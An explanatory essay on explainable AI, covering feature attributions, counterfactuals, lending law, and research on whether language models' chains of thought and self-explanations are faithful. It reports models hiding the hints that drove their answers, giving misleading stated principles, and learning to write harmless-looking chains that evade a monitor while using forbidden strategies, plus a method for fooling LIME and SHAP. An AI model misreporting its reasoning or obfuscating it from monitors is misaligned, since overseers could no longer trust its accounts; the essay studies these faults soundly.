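SHAP scores can be exactly right and still leave out what an applicant most wants to know. Suppose three lenders use models that consider only whether an applicant has a steady job and whether she has a clean payment record, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The first model gives her 1 only if she has both, the second gives her 1 if she has either, and the third gives her the average of the two values. SHAP compares her with someone who has neither and gets 0 from all three models. An applicant with both gets 1 from all three, so SHAP gives each feature a score of 0.5 in every model. These identical scores don't show her that losing her job would lower her result to 0 in the first model and 0.5 in the third, but leave it at 1 in the second.

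The two features can be revealed in either order. For the lender that requires both, the job leaves the output at 0 if it comes first and raises it to 1 if it comes second, so the job's score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. For the lender that requires either, the job adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which again gives 0.5. For the averaging lender, the job adds 0.5 in both orders, so its score is also 0.5. The payment record gets the same scores by the same reasoning.

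| Lender's rule | Output with one feature | SHAP scores | If the applicant lost one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Refused |
| Either is enough | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Still approved |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Depends on the pass mark |

These scores correctly divide the output among the features according to SHAP's rule. They are the same because the rule's averaging removes the differences between the models. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which calculation a lender used, or whether the applicant would keep her loan if she lost her job.

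LIME may give a different answer here, depending on how it weights the four combinations of features. If it weights them equally and leaves out the complexity penalty, it also assigns 0.5 to each feature for all three lenders. But if it ignores the distant case of someone with neither feature, it gives the effect of losing one feature, which is 1 for the lender that requires both, 0 for the lender that requires either and 0.5 for the averaging lender. LIME and SHAP then disagree about two of the three lenders, but neither is wrong, because they measure different things.

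### Counterfactual explanations

If the applicant wants to know what would change the decision, it is simpler to ask the model directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss this kind of explanation as a way to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. A counterfactual method searches for the changed case x′ that is closest to the real case x and gets the desired result:

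minimise d(x, x′), provided that f(x′) is the desired result

The distance d measures how big the change is. Whoever chooses it must decide, for example, whether £8,000 more income is a bigger change than one fewer missed payment. The model's formula doesn't determine the answer, which may differ from one applicant to another. Rudin raises this as an objection to counterfactuals, and also objects that they use only information in the database.

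Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed facts and seeing whether the decision changes. But counterfactuals don't reveal how the model computes its decision. If the averaging lender sets its pass mark at 0.75, it makes the same decisions as the lender that requires both features, so no counterfactual about the decision could distinguish them.

They also hold only if everything else stays the same. The lender with the logistic regression refused an applicant who earned £40,000 and had spent two years at her address, and an income of £52,000 would have been enough. Suppose she finds a job that pays £52,000 but has to move house for it. Her time at the address falls to zero, her score is −3 + 2.6 + 0 = −0.4, and the lender refuses her again. The explanation was true, but only if her time at the address stayed at two years.

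### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as a disagreement if the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but they did not mind that LIME and SHAP produce different numbers. One recalled two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed about whether bankruptcy had counted for or against the refusal.

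The researchers then measured disagreement between LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. They used data on criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One of their measures is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Agreement between two explanation methods can be measured as the fraction of top features they have in common, so two top-five lists that share three features score 0.6. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed much more closely when both scored patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods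 that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations for the same prediction to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

The three lenders show why disagreement alone doesn't prove that a method is faulty. The 86% result is worrying because it suggests that people treat the methods as competing answers to the same question and have no good way to choose between them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable amount of disagreement. That would spare practitioners some confusion, but agreement doesn't show that an explanation is complete. Equal-weighted LIME and SHAP agreed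 perfectly about all three lenders, yet neither showed how the lenders differed.

### Whether attributions can predict a model's behaviour

Many people use attributions to infer what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing. It cites clinical trial research that took SHAP-style scores close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured result.

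Suppose a lender's score depends only on income and is 40 at the baseline income of £20,000 and 70 at £50,000. An attribution method is "complete" if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. Because income is the only feature, a complete method must give it an attribution of 70 − 40 = +30 for an applicant who earns £50,000. The attribution is the same whether the lender's score is still rising at £50,000 or has peaked and begun to fall, so the applicant can't tell from the +30 whether a pay rise would help.

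The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers methods that are complete and also "linear", which means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP is complete and linear, and so is integrated gradients, which adds up a feature's effect along a path from the baseline to the case. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. Then

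(worst-case chance of being right if the output rises) + (worst-case chance of being right if it falls) ≤ 1

No way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than tossing a coin, which scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The proof assumes that a feature can take a continuous range of values, or at least many, and that the model could be any of a flexible set of functions. Neural networks usually satisfy this. The three lenders illustrate the problem, but the theorem doesn't cover them because they have only yes/no features.

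A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks on eight datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and sampled 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range, recorded which direction raised the output more, and checked whether the attribution had predicted this. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tabular data, LIME and plain gradients could do better, which fits their narrower focus on the model's behavior near the case. On images, every method performed close to chance.

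Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on changed inputs. That is good advice for the applicant who wants to know the effect of a pay rise. It would not help someone who wants to know how the model computed her score, because repeated runs show only outputs.

Examining a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better explanation. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) discusses probes, which relate a language model's internal activity to properties such as whether a word is a noun. The correlations can be just as high for an untrained model, so a successful probe doesn't establish that the model learned or used the property. The paper finds few cases in which post hoc explanations were consistently faithful, and reports that the faithfulness of feature attributions varies by task and model.

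### Models built to mislead the explanation

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes how a dishonest lender could hide discrimination from both methods. LIME and SHAP learn about a model by feeding it altered cases, many of which look unlike any real applicant, such as the 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The lender can therefore train a detector to recognise altered cases. Its system discriminates when a case looks real and applies an innocent rule when it looks altered, so LIME and SHAP mostly describe the innocent rule.

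This differs from an accidentally poor approximation because someone has designed the error to fall where it matters. An auditor who gets only the explanations has no protection against it. One who can run the model on real applications could look for the discrimination directly, for example by changing only an applicant's race and comparing the decisions. A good enough detector might notice this test too, however.

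### When equally good models need different explanations

Two papers from 2026 concern the Rashomon problem, which is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The problem is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, if salary and monthly rent rise and fall together in a lender's data, one training run might produce a model that relies mostly on salary, and the next might produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on rent.

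*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such conditions no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts salary first for one model and rent first for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong about one of them, and one that leaves the two features unranked is incomplete. The core proof takes four lines, and a computer program has checked it.

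It is still possible to rank the features of a particular model. The refused applicant wants to know about the model that refused her, and a faithful ranking of its features would answer her even if next month's model needed a different ranking. The result matters more to a bank or a scientist who wants to say what drives loan defaults in general. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that even a faithful post hoc explanation can be arbitrary. An applicant may fairly ask why the lender deployed the model that used her rent when another would have performed as well without it.

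### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin concludes that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models. Her argument is best known for its claim that explanations "must be wrong". Set out step by step, it runs:

1. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. People explain a black box with something simpler than the black box, so the explanation doesn't match perfectly.
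3. It must therefore misrepresent the model for some inputs.
4. The person who receives an explanation can't tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so she can trust neither the explanation nor the model.
5. Where the data consist of meaningful features, an interpretable model is often about as accurate as a black box.
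6. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

The first three steps work for a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but not for every explanation, because a statement can be much simpler than a model and still be true. "With £8,000 more income, you would have scored 80" is one example, and the SHAP scores for the three lenders are another. Such explanations are incomplete rather than wrong, and Rudin criticises incompleteness separately. She reproduces two nearly identical heat maps of where an image classifier looked in a photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

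Another problem with the first step is that two models can produce the same outputs through different computations, as the two calculators illustrated. Rudin gives a real example. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending, and that model depended on race. COMPAS itself might not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. Her example weakens the claim that a perfect match would equal the model, but it strengthens her case against surrogates. She suggests calling them "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

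Much then depends on the fifth step. Rudin's evidence for it is good but comes from particular kinds of problem. She compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a short list of rules that a learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The list and COMPAS have similar error rates. Clerks are also less likely to make a mistake with the short list. If they mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item forms will contain an error. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while interpretable results helped her team find mistakes in the data.

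Lipton defends post hoc explanation because it lets people learn something about an opaque model without giving up predictive performance. A diagnosis model that points to similar past cases may help a doctor even if it reveals nothing about its inner workings. He adds that people explain themselves in much the same way, since we may decide by one process and explain by another. He also worries that doctors' wish for transparent models could hold back better care. But he defends post hoc explanation only on the condition that researchers state what an explanation is for and show evidence that it achieves this.

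Another reply, from philosophers of science, is that a false simplification can still help people understand. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they had no size, and engineers use it because the error is small in ordinary conditions. Lundberg and Lee take a similar view when they define an explanation model as any interpretable approximation of the original. On this view, a LIME formula that leaves out the curve in a lender's model is no more objectionable than a gas law that leaves out the size of molecules.

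The comparison is limited because engineers know when the gas law breaks down and can measure the pressure themselves, while a refused applicant usually doesn't know where the simplification fails and can't run the lender's model to find out. An idealised explanation seems acceptable if the recipient also learns what it leaves out and how well it fits their case, but refusal letters rarely include this information.

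Rudin's conclusion is therefore strongest for lending and criminal justice, where the data have a modest number of meaningful features. It is weaker where no interpretable model performs as well as a black box. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* tries to narrow that performance gap by building interpretability into training. It accepts that post hoc methods can succeed in principle, a more careful position than "must be wrong", but argues that standard training does not guarantee that they will. Rudin's own policy proposal would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make companies that introduce black boxes report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

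### Whether the law demands the actual reasons

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Rudin wrote in 2018 that it was unclear whether the law required explanations to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

A mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract that cost €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, which a made-up justification would not provide, however convincing.

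The court did not require the whole computation, and it said that a complex formula would not be enough because the customer had to be able to understand the explanation. It suggested that a company might tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. So an explanation has to be true of the system that made the decision, but it can leave out most of the steps. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it has to give them to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

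In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", so the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made. A lender that refused someone because of her zip code but told her it was because of her income would break the rule, even if it was right to refuse her.

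But the commentary allows more than one way to choose the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The first comparison is the SHAP calculation for a linear model, and it made income the main reason for the imaginary refusal, at −7 against −6 for the missed payment. Suppose that applicants who only just pass earn £30,000, owe £16,000 and have missed 0.25 payments on average. The second comparison gives −2 for income, 0 for debt and −6 for the missed payment, which makes the missed payment the main reason. Both letters would be lawful and true, but they would lead the applicant to fix different things.

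The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule for many lenders, issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau also warned in 2022 that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check whether the 2022 and 2023 documents still stand before relying on them. The duty to give the actual reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it applies whether or not the guidance stands. A lender that puts SHAP scores from a neural network into its refusal letters must still be able to show that the scores identify factors the network actually used.

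## A system's own account of its reasons

If the lender's system is a language model, the lender can ask it why it refused the applicant instead of using SHAP. Suppose the model replies that her debts are too large for her income. That may be true, and it may be a good reason to refuse a loan, but the refusal may still have had nothing to do with her debts.

### Reasons that support and reasons that explain

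The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts. Its example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but a corrupt minister might introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. If a journalist asks why and she talks about obesity, she gives a reason that supports the tax but played no part in her decision.

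An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses Shakespeare's Othello to distinguish explanatory reasons from normative and motivating ones. Othello kills his wife, Desdemona, because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. No normative reason justifies the murder. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. The explanatory reason is a fact about Othello himself, that he believed she had been unfaithful.

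It is hard to say whether a language model has motivating reasons, since that depends on whether it can take anything to count in favour of an answer. The lender can find an explanatory reason without settling this. If the lender changes only the applicant's postcode and the model then reliably approves her, the postcode helps to explain the refusal, whatever the model wrote about debt. Her debts may still be a normative reason for refusing. The lender can confirm that from her accounts, but they don't show how the model reached its decision.

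### Text before the answer and text after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, can therefore help produce that answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm may first write that the long side is √169 = 13 cm, then use that 13 when it adds up the sides to get 30 cm.

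A self-explanation comes after the answer, usually in reply to a request such as "Why did you choose that?", so it cannot have influenced the answer. It can still be true. A language model's attention layers can draw on internal activity from earlier in the conversation, so some information about how the answer arose may still be available when the model writes its explanation. But the model doesn't have to use that information. It has also learned from human writing how people usually explain decisions, such as refusing a loan, and could produce a convincing explanation from that alone.

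A chain of thought may not affect a model's answer, even though the model writes it first. If the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote beforehand, the chain had no more effect on that answer than an explanation written afterwards.

### Expert systems and shoppers

Expert systems usually explained an answer by printing the rules they had applied. *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1992) argued that such a trace suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. Users often need the argument in a different order, with background knowledge that the program never used. Wick and Thompson therefore treated explanation as a separate problem, to be solved by a second process. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) applied the same approach to plans for machining metal parts.

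A program might diagnose a car fault by ruling out 40 causes in the arbitrary order someone entered them, then conclude that the battery is flat. A trace of the program would list all 40 steps, while a reconstructed explanation would be that a flat battery accounts for both the dim lights and the engine that won't turn. The reconstructed explanation is more useful to the driver, and it doesn't mislead her as long as nobody presents it as a record of the program's steps. An engineer who doubts it can still read the trace. A language model's account of its own reasons resembles the reconstructed explanation, but there is no readable trace to check it against.

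People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

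Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often answer questions about their reasons from general ideas about what makes someone prefer one thing to another, rather than by observing their own minds. In their experiments, outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation gave much the same reasons as the people who had been in it. A person's own account can therefore be sincere and reasonable but contain only what a stranger could have guessed.

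### Hints that models don't mention

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on language models. They reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct one always had the same letter, then asked a new question. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured letter but never mentioned the ordering in their chains of thought. When the bias pointed to a wrong option, the models argued for it in detail. Biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

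Those models are long obsolete, but later researchers kept the basic design:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought.

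The result is a simple fraction:

mention rate = (switched answers whose chain mentions the hint) / (all switched answers)

If a hint changes 40 of 200 answers and the model mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 chains of thought, the rate is 25%. The other 160 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on their answers.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied this test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. They also cite a study by Chua and Evans in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3, which lacks the same training in reasoning. Training for long chains seems to help, but the two studies' rates for R1 differ by 20 percentage points,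 so the rate depends on the hints and the scoring as well as on the model. These rates don't measure the share of a model's explanations that are true.

Barez and colleagues also describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out several steps, including invented arithmetic in which a cosine was 0.8 because 4/5 is 0.8, and arrived at 4. An analysis of the model's internals found that the hint had determined the answer and the written steps had little effect on it.

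### The argument that chain of thought is not explainability

Barez and colleagues build a general case on such results. In outline, it runs:

1. A trustworthy explanation has to be sound (its steps follow correctly), causally relevant (changing a step can change the answer) and complete (it discloses all the relevant causes).
2. Experiments have caught chains of thought failing on each count.
3. The failures probably come from how language models work, so better training may not remove them.
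4. A chain of thought is therefore not enough, without further checks, to make a model interpretable.

The hint experiments are evidence that a model's chain of thought can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues illustrate causal relevance with the example of finding the square root of 144. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the model's chain, the model still answers 12. They also cite experiments in which models solved more problems when meaningless filler such as dots was added, which suggests that some of the benefit of a chain comes from the extra computation rather than the meaning of the words.

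The third step depends on the difference between parallel and sequential work. To divide 24 by 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise an entry in the eight times table and compute the quotient, all at once in different components. A chain of thought is a single sequence of text, so it can present only one of these methods.

Many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

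Some of the argument is weaker than it looks. A model that reasoned badly and reported that reasoning exactly would fail the soundness requirement, even though its explanation would be faithful in the usual sense. The 144 example is also ambiguous, because the model may have used the deleted step and switched to another route once it was gone, as in the circuit with two components that each copied the input. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence about internal computation comes from small models such as Llama 2 7B.

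They want researchers to verify chains of thought, for example by altering individual steps and checking whether the answer changes, or by intervening on the internal activity that corresponds to each step. They don't want people to stop using chains of thought, which help users follow an answer and find mistakes in it.

Barez and colleagues also consider the view that faithfulness isn't always necessary. A model might reach a diagnosis by matching it to similar cases from training and then explain it in textbook terms. The explanation would give a doctor normative reasons to accept the diagnosis that she could check against the patient's symptoms. The view seems right when the reader only has to decide whether the answer is good. But such an explanation doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model will make the same diagnosis when the textbook signs are missing. They also warn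 that these explanations can hide biases and encourage too much trust.

### Is it unfaithful to leave out the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that the hint experiments wrongly count incompleteness as unfaithfulness. A short text has to leave out most of what happened in a large network. If it omits the hint, what it includes may still describe the model's reasoning correctly.

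Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares that marked the correct options. The models did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava then applied other tests to these supposedly unfaithful chains of thought.

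One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain mattered. The answer changed for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for 60% with Llama 3.2 3B and the black squares. A second test retrains the model to unlearn a single reasoning step, then asks the question without a chain of thought. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains that could be tested contained a step whose removal changed the answer. Gemma 3 4B did better on the first test and worse on the second, so the two tests evidently measure different things.

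Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought. They ran the model with mismatched questions and chains and recorded the probability of the hinted answer. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Question | Chain of thought | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
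| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.40 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.45 |

Changing only the question gives a direct effect of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and changing only the chain gives an indirect effect of 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. In the real experiment with the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the metadata hint, and generally smaller for the black squares.

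These chains therefore helped produce the model's answers, but this doesn't make them good explanations of why it switched. Suppose the corrupt minister writes a paper on child obesity that persuades her colleagues to vote for the tax. The paper is a cause of the tax, and everything in it may be true. Someone who asks why the government introduced the tax would still want to know about her husband's company, because it is the reason she wrote the paper.

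Their other argument concerns repeated attempts. If models leave out the hint only for lack of space, some chains should mention it when the model answers many times. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint:

faithful@k = average of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the score for Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. The score stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models and barely rose for the other hints.

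This evidence is less convincing, because the score tends to rise with k even if mentions are random. If two of 20 chains mention the hint, the score is 0.10 for one attempt and 0.76 for ten. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but even with random mentions, the score would stay flat for a hint that models almost never mention. The language model they used to detect mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the chains it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned it. However, they repeated the dots and unlearning tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. In any case, a refused applicant receives only one explanation, whereas the score can count the best of 16.

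Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove the rest of a chain false, and they don't claim that all chains are faithful. But the experiment keeps only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. In those cases, the hint explains why the model chose C instead of B, so leaving it out is much more serious than leaving out one of many background causes. A chain can describe some of the steps faithfully and still not explain that choice.

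### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

The hint test has stopped working on the strongest models because they no longer follow the hints. Claude Opus 4 began to ignore them reliably, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. It assumes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In the paper's example, a model judges that a patient doesn't have heart disease and cites the patient's age. An observer might infer that a different age could change the judgement, so the explanation is misleading if changing the age never does.

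The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a yes/no question about a real record, such as a patient's description, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find another real record that differs from the first in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first answer and guesses how the first model will answer the new question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
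4. The first model answers the new question, and the researchers compare its answer with both guesses.

Their measure, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. A score of 100% would mean that predictors were always right with explanations, and a negative score would mean that explanations made them less accurate.

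Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and five predictors guessed the models' answers. Explanations made the guesses more accurate for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

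The researchers varied whether the model gave its explanation before or after its answer, so not all were self-explanations in the strict sense. The findings were similar when predictors read the models' reasoning traces instead.

Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B. The paper calls such explanations "highly misleading", and the conference abstract of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls them "egregiously misleading".

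In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. A model that followed its stated principle would have carried on both times. GPT-5.2 gave a respectable moral reason for its first choice but did not mention gender, the only thing that changed between the two scenarios.

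Mayne and colleagues checked which changes made misleading explanations more likely. In the income questions, changes to education and occupation had the most effect, while race, sex and age made little difference. The misleading explanations therefore don't seem to reflect a general effort to hide social bias. The models may just be poor at describing how they use the most relevant facts.

### What prediction can't reveal about mechanism

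NSG measures whether an explanation helps to predict a model's outputs. As with the two calculators, this can't establish that the model carried out the steps described. A model might explain a diagnosis by a rule about age and blood pressure that fits its behaviour well, when it actually matches patients to remembered cases. Mayne and colleagues set aside whether an explanation helped to cause the answer. They expect models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so that explanations will increasingly have no causal role.

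A low score doesn't prove unfaithfulness either. If a predictor can already guess that a model will consider cholesterol when it assesses heart disease, a true explanation that mentions cholesterol won't improve the prediction. A model may also answer the same question differently each time, which makes perfect prediction impossible. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency limited Qwen3-32B to an NSG of 77.8% and Gemma 3 27B to 91.0%. The models actually scored about 35%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

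NSG is also an average. It was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but 6.0% for moral dilemmas, so a good overall score is little guide to the score on a new subject. The models in these tests also had no obvious incentive to mislead anyone. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training rewarded models for chains of thought that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write such chains while still using the forbidden strategies.

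### What drives the answer and what drives the explanation

A different approach compares the parts of a question that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, with more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models. The models answered multiple-choice questions and then explained each of their own answers five times, so all the explanations are self-explanations in the strict sense.

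Admoni and colleagues used LIME to score how much each word in a question contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation. They then compared the two word rankings using the Spearman correlation.

In one question about sailing, the words "sails" and "windy" drove the answer, which was "windy". The best of the five explanations relied on similar words, described how wind fills the sails, and scored 0.25. The worst shifted the emphasis to calm seas and scored 0.08.

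Most correlations were low. On a set of common-sense questions, the correlation with LIME averaged 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations. Correlations were about the same for correct and incorrect answers. People probably wouldn't have noticed a problem, since three annotators in a small study rated the untuned models' explanations 2.92 out of 3 for plausibility on average.

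These scores are only as reliable as the attribution method. On the same questions, a method based on integrated gradients gave an average of 0.42 instead of 0.18. On the reported figures, the two methods hardly agree at all about which of the five explanations was best, although Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate. The methods had the same first choice about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items would give the same figures on average.

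An explanation can be false even when it relies on the same words as the answer. For example, a model can rely on "income" in both and still misdescribe how it used income. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is false, because writing a clear paragraph is a different task from choosing an option and may depend on different words.

Admoni and colleagues trained the models to prefer their more consistent explanations. This raised the average LIME correlation for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.18 to 0.21, with little change in accuracy. The gains largely disappeared when the researchers used a different attribution method. They argue that the models weren't just exploiting quirks of LIME, because a second measure of similarity also improved. But that measure uses the same LIME scores, so it can't rule out that the models were exploiting those quirks.

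### Do models know themselves better than outsiders do?

An explanation might help a predictor only because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease, which any competent model could have written. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Nisbett and Wilson made the same comparison between participants and outsiders. If a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider can't get from its inputs and outputs, its own explanations should help the predictor more.

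They did, for all five families. The table gives NSG for the three strongest models in each.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage of self-explanations over explanations from outside models is small but statistically robust, and it persisted even when the outside model was stronger. Explanations from outside models provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit of self-explanations here did not come from self-knowledge.

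The source of the remainder is unclear. Some models could have drawn on a private reasoning trace, but the Gemma models don't write one and still had an advantage. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models may be able to inspect their own reasoning and report on it, or may have learned facts about their own habits during training. With the second kind of knowledge, a shopper who knows she tends to pick the last item she looks at could correctly explain her choice of stockings without having noticed how she made it.

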